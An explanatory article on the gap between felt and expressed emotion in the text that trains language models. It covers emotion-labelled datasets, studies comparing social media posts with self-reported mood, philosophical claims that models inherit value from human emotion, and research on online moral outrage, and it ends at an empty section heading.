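# Expressed and Felt Emotion in the Data That Trains AI

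## What is the difference between expressed and felt emotion in AI training data?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about human emotion from text. People write about what angers or delights them, paid workers label short passages with emotion words, and raters score a model's answers. A *felt reaction* is the emotion a person experiences in response to something. An *expressed reaction* is what the person writes, says or marks about an emotion, whether or not it matches the feeling. The two often agree, which is why a friend's mood usually comes through in a message, but they can differ, and a model receives only the expressed reaction. How much this matters depends on what one hopes the model has learned. Some philosophers think that people detect good and bad through their emotions. If they are right, a faithful enough record of human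 emotion might teach a machine something about value.

### From an event to a label

In an invented example, Marta, who rents a flat, reads in the local news that a landlord evicted a tenant by changing the locks while she was recovering from surgery. Marta is angry at the landlord. She is also afraid, because her own lease ends in the spring, and a little ashamed, because her neighbour has been ill for weeks and Marta has not checked in. Her feelings depend on her as much as on the event. Another landlord reading the story might feel mostly irritation at the reporter, and someone who has read six eviction stories that week might feel very little.

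Marta then decides whether to comment. Many readers close the page, and their reactions leave no trace. Marta might do the same if her own landlord followed her account. Suppose she writes, "Disgusting. She could barely stand up and he changed the locks. People like this should be named." She hasn't lied, but her comment leaves out her fear and shame and expresses her anger in the language of disgust.

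Omissions like Marta's are common. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts that combined text with an image, and asked each post's author what the event had made them feel and what the post expressed. People expressed fewer emotions than they had felt in 60% of the posts and more in 2%.

Marta's comment then gets hundreds of replies and people repost it elsewhere, while a comment from someone who wrote only that the story made them sad stays at the bottom of the page. Anyone who later collects the most popular comments, or every copy of each comment, will find more of Marta's anger than of the other reader's sadness.

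Emotion datasets are filtered as they are collected. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, built a widely used dataset of about 58,000 comments from the discussion site Reddit. They removed comments containing words from a list of offensive and adult terms, but kept milder vulgarity because they thought it central to negative emotion. They kept only comments of 3 to 30 tokens (words and punctuation marks). They also used a preliminary model to guess the emotion in each comment, and removed some of the comments with the most common emotions. Marta's comment has 20 tokens and would pass the length test, but it would have been excluded if she had used stronger swear words or explained herself for another two sentences.

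Labeling is the last step. Demszky and colleagues showed each comment to at least three raters, without the author's name or the forum it came from, and asked which emotions the writer had expressed. A rater who sees Marta's three sentences this way doesn't know about the news story and may well think "he" is the writer's husband. The rater ticks "disgust", and the dataset records her text with that one label, although she felt angry, frightened and ashamed.

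### The parts of an emotion

Saying that Marta "felt angry" combines several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) separates them with the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker's appraisal, or evaluation of what the situation means for them, is that the bear is dangerous. The bodily changes are a faster heartbeat and higher blood pressure. The experience is the unpleasant feeling of fear, and the expression is the lifted eyelids and dropped jaw. The hiker also focuses on the bear and gets ready to run.

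Appraisal is the part that best explains why one event produces different emotions in different people. Bagdon and colleagues had the writer of each post rate 21 statements about the event behind it, including whether the event was sudden, whether someone else had caused it and whether it clashed with the writer's own standards. Marta would rate the last two high, but the landlord who blames the reporter would not.

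Some theorists define an emotion by the experience, some by the evaluation, and others by the readiness to act. They also disagree about how closely an emotion's parts are linked. The psychologist Klaus Scherer defines an emotion as an episode in which most of the parts change together, whereas psychological constructionists, who think that people construct emotions in the moment from more general ingredients, argue that the parts correlate only weakly. The dispute matters in practice for training data because researchers who say they know what an author felt are nearly always relying on what the author told them, often long after the event. That report is itself an expressed reaction, though the author is better placed to give it than a stranger is to guess. Bagdon and colleagues acknowledge that their authors' appraisals may be affected by faulty memory and by social desirability, the tendency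 to give answers that others would approve of.

Even facial expressions may not be direct evidence of what a person feels. Paul Ekman argued that basic emotions produce characteristic facial expressions, which people can partly mask to follow cultural rules. Alan Fridlund replied that people adjust their expressions to their audience, to signal what they will do or what they want others to do. People have far more room to adjust a comment they type for strangers than to adjust their faces.

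Two further terms, valence and activation, describe emotions by degree. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and activation, which many papers call arousal, is how calm or stirred up the person is. The psychologist James Russell arranged emotion words in a circle on these two axes. Elation is pleasant and activated, serenity is pleasant and calm, and depression is unpleasant and low in activation. Anger and fear are close together because both are unpleasant and activated. They differ in appraisal, since anger concerns a wrong and fear concerns a danger. A dataset that recorded only valence and activation would show that the eviction upset Marta, but not whether she thought that the tenant had suffered an injustice or that she might be next.

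### Where emotional data enters a model

Most of the emotion in AI training data enters during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* why this should teach a model about emotion. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that tracks the writer's state will predict the next words better. Pretraining therefore teaches a model how people in various states tend to write, and which events tend to come before which reactions in text.

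Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic also looked for the result inside one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded the internal activity that went with each emotion word. The main axis of variation in these patterns correlated with human ratings of valence (0.81), and the second with ratings of activation (0.66). The finding is solid but modest because, as the researchers point out, a much simpler system given only the emotion words might show a similar layout. A model could learn this layout from expressed emotion alone.

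Emotion-labelled datasets are far smaller and more explicit. Each entry pairs a text with one or more emotion words, and a model trained on the pairs learns to predict which words a labeller would choose. It matters a great deal whether the labels come from the person who wrote the text (author labels) or from someone else who reads it (observer labels). *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, uses observer labels, which it describes as recording what most people think the speaker might have felt. Author labels don't always record felt emotion either. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gathered 729 posts labelled by the 123 people who wrote them, but it asked those people which emotions the post expressed. Marta would honestly leave her shame out of her answer because she felt it without expressing it.

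The remaining source is post-training, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. This teaches the model which tone people approve of when a chatbot answers someone who is upset, but much less about the upsetting event. If Marta tells a chatbot about the eviction, a rater can judge whether the reply is kind and useful without feeling anything about the tenant.

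Post-training also builds on what the model learned in pretraining. Developers cannot specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, and Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the model fills the gaps with its knowledge of human behaviour. They tested eight messages, including a complaint about a useless answer and a confession of nervousness about AI. Each time, the internal pattern for "loving" was stronger at the start of the assistant's reply than at the end of the user's message. This increase suits a caring role, whatever the user feels.

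### The inheritance claim

According to the perceptual theory of emotion, emotions present things as good or bad, much as sight presents things as red or round. Each kind of emotion attributes a particular property to its object. Fear attributes danger, sadness attributes loss, and anger attributes a slight or a wrong. An emotion is fitting when its object has that property, so Marta's anger is fitting if the landlord wronged the tenant and unfitting if the reporter invented the story. The philosopher Robert Roberts describes emotions as ways of seeing a situation in the light of one's concerns, as when a father who cares about his daughter sees a fire as a threat to her. Christine Tappolet describes them as perceptual experiences of value. On Tappolet's account, fear gives a person some reason to believe that a thing is dangerous, just as seeing blue gives some reason to believe that a thing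 is blue, though further evidence can defeat either reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) notes that some sentimentalists go further and take emotions to be the primary source of moral knowledge. Critics of the perceptual theory doubt that emotions are enough like sight to support it.

The inheritance claim builds on this theory. If emotions are perceptions of value, then a vast record of human emotional reactions is also a record of perceptions of value. A model that learns the patterns in that record may then gain derivative access to value, meaning knowledge of what is good or bad that comes from other people's emotional reactions rather than from having emotions itself. Similarly, someone blind from birth can learn from sighted people which fruits turn red when they ripen.

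The claim does not require that models feel anything. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) reaches a similar position from biology. In this account, natural selection weeded out organisms that were poor at telling good conditions from bad ones, the survivors' descendants wrote the text that language models are trained on, and the models absorb human values from it along with facts. But Heylighen argues that the models have only "acquired preferences" and do not experience valence, because nothing in a prompt can threaten or sustain them.

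The claim requires that Marta's anger be a fair guide to the wrong in the eviction, that her comment and its label be a fair guide to her anger, and that training pick up the connection. The perceptual theory supports only the first of these. The other two concern the records and what models learn from them.

There is some reason for caution about what models learn from emotional words. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, start from the idea that emotion influences people when they write about morality, so models may learn statistical associations between emotional words and moral verdicts. They added an opening such as "Feeling joy" or "Feeling sadness" to short descriptions of everyday conduct and asked seven models to rate how acceptable the conduct was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the most sensitive model, positive emotions raised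 the rating by an average of 1.21 points and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. Larger models' ratings mostly shifted less, and human annotators' ratings showed no such systematic shift. So at least some models have learned a link between emotion and verdict that human readers do not apply to the same kind of text.

### Noise, bias and selection

A record of emotion can be wrong in different ways, which need different remedies. The mildest is random noise, meaning errors that don't lean in any one direction. For example, one rater clicks the wrong box, and another imagines a husband at the locked door and ticks "fear". Marta writes "disgusting" on Tuesday but would have written "outrageous" on Wednesday. With enough raters and posts, these errors largely cancel out.

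Collecting more data does not remove a bias that people share. If nearly everyone who comments on evictions leaves out the fear and the shame, even ten thousand comments will mostly lack them. Observers can share an error too. Bagdon and colleagues had three readers guess the main emotion in each of 1,440 posts, and scored agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Single readers scored 0.47 against the writers' own answers, and a majority vote of the three scored only 0.48. Pairs of readers scored 0.57 against each other. If the readers' errors had been independent, they would have agreed with each other less than with the writers, because comparing two readers would have combined the errors of both.

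Readers can make the same mistake without sharing a prejudice. One author had posted a picture in memory of his dead mother and labelled it "sadness". Two of the three readers saw a happy family photograph and chose "joy", because the post didn't say that she had died.

Selective recording leaves some feelings out of the data. Even if every comment under the eviction story were sincere and every label correct, the collection would misrepresent how readers took the news if those who felt a tired sadness closed the page without commenting. Bagdon and colleagues' data are good for comparing feeling with expression, but they have this limit by design because the researchers asked people to recall events they had posted about. The filters in *GoEmotions* add a further, intentional selection. Demszky and colleagues capped the most common emotions, and admiration still appeared 30 times as often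 as grief. A model trained on those comments can learn how people express grief on Reddit, but it cannot learn from them how often people grieve. Collecting more comments would not fix this, because the data would still exclude readers who don't comment.

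## How well do people's written words match what they report feeling?

The obvious check is to ask the writer. If Marta's phone had prompted her several times a day to report how she felt during the week of the eviction story, a researcher could have compared her answers with everything she posted that week. Psychologists call this method experience sampling. People answer about the present moment or the past hour, so memory has little time to distort their answers.

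Researchers usually summarise the match as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, the score for the text and the reported feeling rise and fall together in exact proportion. At 0 there is no such relation, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for, so at a correlation of 0.3, the text score accounts for only 9% of the variation in reported feeling.

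### Counting emotion words

Much of this research scores text by counting emotion words. The standard program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), has lists of positive and negative words and calculates what percentage of a text's words are on each list. Psychologists have used it to describe how mood changes over a day and how long distress lasts after a traumatic event. This work assumes that people who use more sad words are sadder.

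Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into …*, tested whether the emotion words in people's Facebook posts reflect how they feel, using four experience-sampling studies of 311 young adults. How people said they felt during the day did not predict the emotion words in their posts, and the words did not predict how they said they felt. When the researchers simulated much larger numbers of observations, they found significant associations, but in three of the six models these were in the wrong direction, so collecting more posts could make a researcher more confident in a wrong answer.

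Facebook may be a bad place to look, since everyone there has an audience. In *The Language of Well-Being*, Sun and colleagues (2020) studied ordinary speech instead. Students wore a recorder that captured 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes, and four times a day they reported their emotions over the past hour. For the 185 students with enough data, Sun and colleagues compared 1,579 of these reports with what the student had said around the same time. The association was 0.00 between positive words and positive emotion, and 0.01 between negative words and negative emotion (these are standardised coefficients, which read much like correlations). The sample was big enough to detect an association of about 0.12 at least 80% of the time, so any link was probably tiny.

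Word lists are an imprecise way to measure emotion. Sun and colleagues cite a check in which three people read 1,000 uses of listed words in context and judged that about 30% did not convey the intended emotion. For example, "great" would count as positive even in "a great disaster". Marta wrote "People like this", so if a list included "like" as a positive word, her comment would count as having one pleasant word and one unpleasant word.

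The words people use in diaries have matched their reported feelings somewhat better. In two diary studies that Sun and colleagues summarise, of 206 and 139 people, those who used more negative words about the events of their lives also reported more sadness and anger. Positive words were associated with reported positive emotion only in the first study. Because these studies compare people with one another, they don't establish that a given person writes more gloomily on her worse days, which would have to be true for her writing to serve as a record of her reactions.

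### When a person does the reading

Kross and colleagues also had judges read the Facebook posts and rate how emotional they were. In every analysis, those ratings predicted how the writers felt, so the posts contained information about feeling that the word counts missed.

The recordings of speech gave the same result. Listeners who heard about three minutes of sound from an hour rated the student's emotions in that hour, and Sun and colleagues averaged the ratings of up to six listeners. The association with the student's own report was 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion. The listeners had the advantage of hearing tone of voice, which someone who reads a comment does not have. (How far strangers misread authors is a large subject of its own, for a later section.)

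In *Emotion in Social Media*, Panger (2017) had people, rather than strangers, rate the emotions in their own recent posts. He also collected a week of experience-sampling reports from the same people, 344 on Facebook and 352 on Twitter. The emotions people saw in their posts had what he calls a low-to-moderate correlation with the emotions they reported that week. Among Facebook users, the match was weaker for those who paid more attention to privacy and to how they came across, as one would expect if people manage what they show.

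Panger then scored the same posts with LIWC. The scores correlated at only about 0.2 with the writers' own ratings of their posts. That is unsurprising, since the median Facebook post had eight words and only one was on a LIWC emotion list. The scores correlated with the week of mood reports at 0.09 on Facebook and 0.06 on Twitter, and neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

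These two losses matter differently for AI. Counting words misses most of what a post conveys, but current language models read far better than a word list does, so we can infer little about them from this loss. The other loss occurs because people leave some of what they feel out of their posts, and even a reader who understood every post exactly as its author did would miss it. This loss may be smaller than Panger's figures suggest, because he compared posts with a whole week's mood, and a post can honestly express a feeling that was unusual for that week. A clever reader might also pick up clues that the author never meant as expressions of emotion. For example, the students in the recordings reported less positive emotion when they were talking about mathematics, and more when they were talking a lot about anything (0.20).

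Other studies compare posts with longer-lasting states, such as depression or satisfaction with life, and have found a slightly stronger match, mostly in negative words. Settanni and Marengo (2015), in *Sharing feelings online*, collected a year of Facebook posts and comments from 201 Italian adults, who also filled in a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress in recent months. Sadness words correlated with overall distress at 0.32 and positive words at 0.02. Negative words correlated with distress at 0.40 among people aged 25 and under, but at only 0.06 among older people. The researchers suggest that older users may hide bad feelings to avoid worrying their families, or may be more private. Liu, Tov and colleagues, in *Do Facebook Status Updates Reflect Subjective Well-Being?*, likewise found that negative expressions on Facebook were related to satisfaction with life, while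 positive ones were not. This may be because people often write positive things out of politeness.

Results from small samples deserve less weight. Seabrook, Kern and colleagues (2018) studied 29 Facebook users and 49 Twitter users in *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics*. Among the Facebook users, people whose use of negative words changed more from one post to the next were more depressed (a correlation of 0.44). Among the Twitter users, people whose use of negative words varied more overall were less depressed (−0.34).

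### Whole populations

In November 2020, during the second wave of COVID-19 in Austria, the newspaper *Der Standard* asked visitors to its website about their mood every day for 20 days and received 268,128 answers. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (Pellert, Metzler and colleagues, 2022) compared the daily share of positive answers with the sentiment of 452,013 posts in the newspaper's discussion forum, measured by averaging scores from LIWC and a neural network. The correlation was 0.93, and daily changes in sentiment accounted for 70% of the variation in daily changes in reported mood.

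The researchers repeated the test on tweets by Austrian users, following a plan they had registered in advance, and found a correlation of 0.63. The paper also reports 0.90 for Twitter, but that analysis included accounts with far more followers and shifted the tweets by a day, and neither choice was in the plan. The lower figure is fairer, but it is imprecise because it is based on only 20 daily data points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.84.

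In Britain, the polling company YouGov asks about 2,000 adults each week how they have felt. Metzler, Pellert and Garcia (2022), in *Using Social Media Data to Capture Emotions Before and During COVID-19*, compared the answers with 1.54 billion British tweets. They registered their predictions before analysing the data, then tested them on data that already existed and on data from the following months. In both periods, sadness and anxiety in tweets correlated well with the survey answers. Joy detected by a neural network correlated reasonably well with reported happiness, but in the second period the frequency of LIWC's positive words did not correlate significantly with how many people said they were happy.

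The figures for individuals and for populations hardly look as if they describe the same thing.

| Source | Who or what | Score for the text | Report of feeling | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 185 students | positive words in speech | positive emotion in the past hour | 0.00 |
| Sun and colleagues | 181 students | listeners' ratings | positive emotion in the past hour | 0.37 |
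| Panger | 352 Twitter users | positive minus negative words | mood over a week | 0.06 |
| Settanni and Marengo | 201 Facebook users | sadness words over a year | distress in recent months | 0.32 |
| Pellert and colleagues | 20 days of Austrian tweets | words and neural network | daily share of positive moods | 0.63 |
| Pellert and colleagues | 20 days of forum posts | words and neural network | daily share of positive moods | 0.93 |

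Both sets of figures can be right, and a small model shows how. Suppose that each person's feeling on a given day is the sum of a public mood, which everyone shares, and a private part to do with their own job, health and family. Suppose that the score of what they write is also the public mood plus a private part, and make the worst possible assumption, that the two private parts have nothing to do with each other. Let the public mood have a variance of 1 and each private part a variance of 24. For a single person followed over many days, the correlation between feeling and text is then

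1 / (1 + 24) = 0.04.

Now average 1,000 people each day. The private parts are independent from one person to the next, so averaging divides their variance by 1,000, and the correlation between the two daily averages becomes

1 / (1 + 0.024) = 0.98.

In this invented population, nobody's writing reflects their private joys or troubles, yet the daily averages of expressed and reported emotion still match almost perfectly. A close match across a population therefore doesn't show that individual posts reflect what their writers felt.

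Averaging across people does not remove an error they share. The correlation between the averages falls to 0.69 if everyone's writing also contains a shared fluctuation that is unrelated to feeling and has the same variance as the public mood. A joke format that spreads across the platform for a few days could cause such a fluctuation. The correlation stays close to 0.69 however many people are included.

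The public mood also has to vary for anyone to track it. Metzler and colleagues found the strongest correlations in the period that included the first COVID-19 outbreak, when emotions changed a lot. They suggest that very different people react to a crisis in similar ways, and that users of a platform also write about the feelings of non-users. Either would help explain why tweets could track a representative survey even though Twitter users are not representative. Pellert and colleagues suggest that emotions on the Austrian forum may also spread from people who post to people who only read, in which case the posts would partly cause the mood they seem to reflect.

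The population results are probably the closer analogy for pretraining. A language model learns from thousands of people who responded to evictions, not from following Marta through her week, so it will pick up what their responses have in common much more reliably than what is peculiar to any one of them. This is somewhat encouraging for the inheritance claim, but the model will also pick up the errors those responses share.

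### Changes and levels

A correlation ignores the average and scale of each series, so the result for the *Der Standard* forum would still have been 0.93 if every post had been much gloomier than its author, by the same amount each day. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high correlates perfectly with the temperature. These studies show that text can track when a public feels better or worse, but not that it can measure how good or bad the public feels.

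Metzler and colleagues used two methods to measure how often British men expressed sadness on Twitter in the spring of 2019 and again in the spring of 2020. LIWC found sadness in 6.0% of cases before the pandemic and 6.6% during it, while their neural network found 15.0% and 16.4%. None of these percentages is an estimate of how many men were sad. Both methods showed a relative rise of about a tenth, but the neural network found two and a half times as much sadness as LIWC. For women, the rises matched less closely, at 18% and 13%.

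Comparing levels of emotion requires asking the same people the same questions about their posts and their lives, as Panger did. Facebook posts were more positive on average than people's daily experience, and tweets were more negative. Posts on both platforms also expressed more energy and alertness and less sleepiness. The differences were small, averaging about 0.16 points per emotion on a five-point scale. This suggests that social media was not all boasting or all rage, at least for these volunteers in the mid-2010s. The average may hide larger differences for particular topics, though, including atypical ones such as evictions.

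Leaving out periods with little speech also raises the average level of positive emotion reported. In the reports with enough accompanying speech for Sun and colleagues to analyse, students' positive emotion averaged 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.46 across all the same students' reports during the recording period. People were happier when they were talking, or talked more when they were happy, and in either case a record of what they say overrepresents the times they felt better.

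Levels matter for the inheritance claim because value comes in degrees. Someone who learns from human reactions that an eviction is worse than a late bus also needs to learn how much worse. If people write about both in the same furious language, a model could learn the correct order but get the size of the difference badly wrong.

### Is self-report a good standard?

All of these comparisons take people's reports as the standard, but a report is also an expressed reaction. To report her feelings by phone, Marta has to notice her state, find a word or number for it, and be willing to share it with a stranger. She may not recognise her shame, or she may recognise it and still answer "a bit tired".

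The length of time a question covers affects the answers. A question about the past hour relies on fresh memory, but YouGov asks about a week and Settanni and Marengo's questionnaire about months. People can't add up months of feeling, so they rely on what stands out and on their general idea of what they are like. Panger's data allow a direct comparison, because he used the same standard scale of negative emotion to ask people how they generally feel and in the week's momentary reports. In the Twitter sample, negative words correlated at 0.16 with the general answers and 0.06 with the momentary ones. The Facebook sample showed no correlation with either (−0.03 and 0.01), so the Twitter result is at most a hint that people write in keeping with their self-image more than with their passing states.

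Momentary reports are the better standard for reactions, because reactions are momentary, but asking about a feeling may change it. Fan, Varamesh and colleagues (2018), in *Does putting your emotions into words make you feel better?*, note that in earlier studies, putting feelings into words could weaken both positive and negative emotions. If so, answering the phone makes Marta a little less angry, and so does writing the comment.

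Some flaws in self-report make text seem a worse guide to feeling than it is. If people pick their numbers carelessly, the random error pulls correlations towards zero. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. For the speech recordings, Sun and colleagues put the reliability of the students' positive reports at 0.84 and of the listeners' ratings at 0.85, so the corrected correlation is about 0.37 / √(0.84 × 0.85) = 0.44. This is a modest increase, and the correction leaves the word-count correlations at zero.

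Social desirability can instead make the match look closer than it is. Someone who thinks anger is unseemly may leave it out of her posts and also deny it to the researcher, so that her two accounts agree but are both wrong. Panger's comparison is open to this problem because the same people rated their posts and their moods. Anonymous surveys like the one at *Der Standard* reduce it, though people also like to think well of themselves in private.

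Heart rate and sweating don't depend on what a person is willing to admit, so measuring them could settle some questions about what that person feels. If Marta wrote that she was shaking with rage while her pulse was at its resting rate, there would be reason to doubt her. But a racing heart mostly indicates activation, which occurs with fear, anger, delight and climbing stairs, and it can't show that the anger is about a tenant. Before researchers can use a bodily pattern as a sign of anger in particular, they must find out which pattern goes with anger, usually by asking people what they feel.

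A review by the psychologists Iris Mauss and Michael Robinson, cited by Sun and colleagues, also found that self-reports, bodily measures and behaviour typically correspond only weakly. This could be due to the instruments or, if the constructionists are right that an emotion's parts are only loosely linked, to emotion itself. In the second case, a person's pulse and her own account can differ even when both are accurate. The perceptual theory is about how things seem to the person, and her own account, despite its faults, is better evidence of that than her pulse.

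### How large is the gap?

There is no single figure, and the uncertainty is wide. Suppose that momentary reports correlate with the true feeling at 0.8, which is a guess and perhaps too high. If a reading of someone's words correlates with their report at 0.37, as the listeners' ratings did, its correlation with the feeling could mathematically be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.85. The extremes are unlikely, but the range includes cases in which the words are a better guide to the feeling than the report is. This could happen if Marta wrote her comment while furious and told the phone an hour later that she was fine.

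The range is narrower for populations. With the same guess of 0.8 and the forum's 0.93, the correlation between the text and the true public mood would have to be between 0.52 and 0.96. It is therefore fairly safe to say that large amounts of text can track shared changes in feeling, at least in eventful times and with a decent scoring method, but much less safe to infer an author's feelings from a single post.

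There is little doubt that some gap exists between what people feel and what they write. In Bagdon and colleagues' study, most posts left out some of what their writers said they had felt. The writers may have misremembered some of those feelings, but it is unlikely that most of them invented a fear or shame they never had.

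## Is outrage online felt or put on for an audience?

People often feel more than they post, but they usually suspect that others express more outrage online than they feel. Marta's comment condemned a landlord she had never met, in front of strangers whose good opinion she might want. *Strategic outrage* is outrage whose effect on an audience shapes how people express it. It can still be sincere, just as people can dress for a funeral with the other mourners in mind and still grieve.

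### Why condemning a wrongdoer can win trust

People punish strangers for wronging other strangers, even though doing so takes effort and can provoke retaliation. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) explain this as a way of advertising one's own character. Their model is a game between a Signaller and a Chooser. Some Signallers are trustworthy, meaning that they benefit from cooperating once someone trusts them, and others are exploitative, meaning that they benefit from cheating. The Chooser wants a trustworthy partner but can see only whether the Signaller accepted a loss to punish a selfish person.

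Punishment is informative about trustworthiness only if trustworthy people tend to lose less by punishing. Jordan and colleagues give two reasons why they might. Trustworthy people tend to be those who benefit from long-term cooperation, so they also gain more from deterring selfishness, for example because the victim returns the favor later. They also attract more partners, who can protect them from retaliation. Exploitative people can punish too, but their losses will more often outweigh the benefit of a new partner.

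Some numbers, which match one of the researchers' simulations, show how this works. Suppose that punishing is cheap enough to be worthwhile for 40% of trustworthy Signallers and 10% of exploitative ones. Suppose also that a Chooser who accepted everyone would gain 1 per stranger from the trustworthy and lose 2 from the exploitative. The results of three policies, per stranger she meets, are then

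- accept everyone: 1 − 2 = −1
- accept only those who punish: 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.2
- accept only those who don't punish: 0.6 × 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.2.

She does best by trusting punishers, which gives Signallers a reason to punish when it is easy. If punishing were easy for 40% of both groups, trusting punishers would bring her 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so nobody would gain trust by punishing.

The model also predicts when punishment should stop working as a signal. Suppose that Signallers can also help others, and that helping takes little effort for 80% of the trustworthy and 10% of the exploitative. If the effort of helping is independent of the effort of punishing within each group, the Chooser's expected gain from accepting people who punish but don't help is 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = −0.1, so she should ignore punishment once she can see who helps.

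Jordan and colleagues tested this with people who played online for small sums. One player, the Signaller, could pay to punish someone who had refused to share money. Another, the Chooser, then decided how much money to entrust to the Signaller. Choosers sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent non-punishers, and punishers returned 8 points more, so the extra trust was justified. When Signallers could also share money themselves, only 30% punished, compared with 41% when they could not. Punishers in that version received only 4 points more, after controlling for whether they had shared, and were no more trustworthy than non-punishers.

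The theory is less certain to apply to comments. Punishing someone in the game cost money, whereas Marta's comment took a minute, and a dishonest person could have typed the same three sentences just as quickly. Condemning others may still be riskier for people with something to hide, because someone might look into their conduct, but the game did not test this.

### Outrage that nobody can reward

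Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, argue that concern for reputation affects outrage even when there is no reputation to gain, which would mean that outrage is not only a performance. Their explanation is that people are observed so often that it is easier to assume an audience than to keep checking for one. They imagine an office worker who misses a charity collection because of a meeting and later sees a stranger insult a homeless person in the street. She may be angrier than if she had been able to donate, even though no colleague is there to see her reaction.

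In seven online experiments, 8,440 people rated their outrage at someone who had been given 30 cents and had refused to split it with another player. Half of the raters also had 30 cents of their own, which they could share with a different person. All the players were anonymous, and there were no further rounds. If anyone had been watching, the raters who could share would already have shown their character through that choice, and an observer would have learned little more from seeing them condemn someone else.

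Raters with no chance to share reported an average outrage of 35.18 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 30.22 for those who could share. Both groups rated the same selfish act, so the five-point difference came from the rater's own situation. It is only about a sixth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. Jordan and Rand also acknowledge that people wouldn't normally use the word "outraged" for ratings this low.

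The researchers checked several other explanations. Some raters might have believed that other players could affect their earnings, but in the two experiments that asked about this, the effect remained when those raters were excluded. Raters who had kept their own money might have felt hypocritical about condemning someone else for doing the same. To test this, Jordan and Rand invited everyone from their largest experiment back about two weeks later to give them all a chance to share. The original effect was weaker among those who now shared than among those who didn't (standardised effects of 0.07 and 0.18), but present in both groups. So hypocrisy may explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

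Raters who could not share also thought that punishing would improve their reputation more, and this belief statistically accounted for 61% of the effect in the three experiments that measured it. This evidence is weaker because raters answered the reputation question after rating their outrage, and angrier people may have viewed punishment more favorably.

The extra five points may mean that people who couldn't share felt angrier, or that they felt the same and were keener to say so, using the scale to condemn someone. Jordan and Rand say that their data can't separate the two. Their largest experiment slightly favours a change in feeling, since it asked only how angry people were, in neutral terms, and still found the effect. Those participants also said they had cared more about seeming good to themselves (3.38 on a scale from 1 to 7) than to others (2.87) or to the experimenters (2.74).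 Someone who is anonymous, has nothing to win and mostly wants to think well of herself is not putting on a show in the usual sense. Outrage can serve a person's reputation and still be felt, because someone whose anger rises when punishing would look good doesn't need to calculate the benefit.

The same pattern appeared when people had to pay to punish. In four experiments with 6,076 people, 32% of those with no chance to share paid 5 cents to fine the selfish player, compared with 27% of those who could share. However, people who did better on reasoning and comprehension questions showed the effect in their outrage ratings, which were free, but not in their spending. Posting a comment is nearly free too, so more careful people may be no less susceptible to the effect online than anyone else.

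### What likes teach people to post

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, examined whether likes and shares from an audience lead people to post more outrage. They defined outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a violation of one's morals, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a program on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise outrage, and it matched the labels 75% of the time. They then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh, a US Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault, and the rest about a United Airlines passenger who was hurt while being forced off an overbooked plane.

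If a user's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as before, the user was likely to post 2–3% more outrage the next day. The analysis controlled for how much the person tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had posted in the past week and how popular their other tweets were. For someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day, 2–3% is one extra tweet every three to five days. If each further doubling had the same effect, a thousandfold increase in likes (about ten doublings) would go with 22–34% more outrage. The effect was larger for people who were newer to the platform, as expected if they were still learning what their audience likes. For negative tweets in general, the effect was weaker in the Kavanaugh group and absent in the United group.

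Users whose friends and followers were more politically extreme also posted more outrage, whatever their own politics, and likes affected them less. We can't tell from records of tweets whether they picked up the habit from the people around them or were already often outraged and sought out extreme company.

Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a made-up network, then chose 30 times between reposting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. They could earn a bonus by collecting likes. In the first experiment, people who had seen a mostly outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet on their first choice by about five to one, while those who had seen a neutral feed favoured the neutral tweet by 1.7 to one. Outraged tweets then earned more likes, and both groups chose them increasingly often. In the second experiment, people in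 the neutral network were rewarded for neutral tweets and learned to choose those instead. Feedback can therefore lead people to post either more outrage or less.

The experiments don't show that feedback changes feelings. Participants chose between tweets that other people had written, and nobody asked how angry they were. Someone who felt nothing could have earned the full cash bonus. Twitter users write their own tweets, so the increase there could have several explanations. A user who gets more likes might seek out and find more things to be angry about, voice anger they would previously have kept to themselves, or just use stronger language.

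Brady and colleagues state that they measured expression, not emotion. They suggest that platform design may separate the two, so that people keep posting outrage after they have tired of feeling it, and their peers overestimate how angry everyone is. They propose recruiting volunteers who agree to let researchers vary the feedback they receive. Researchers could then use experience sampling to test whether the volunteers feel angrier when they express more outrage.

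### When the feeling may change too

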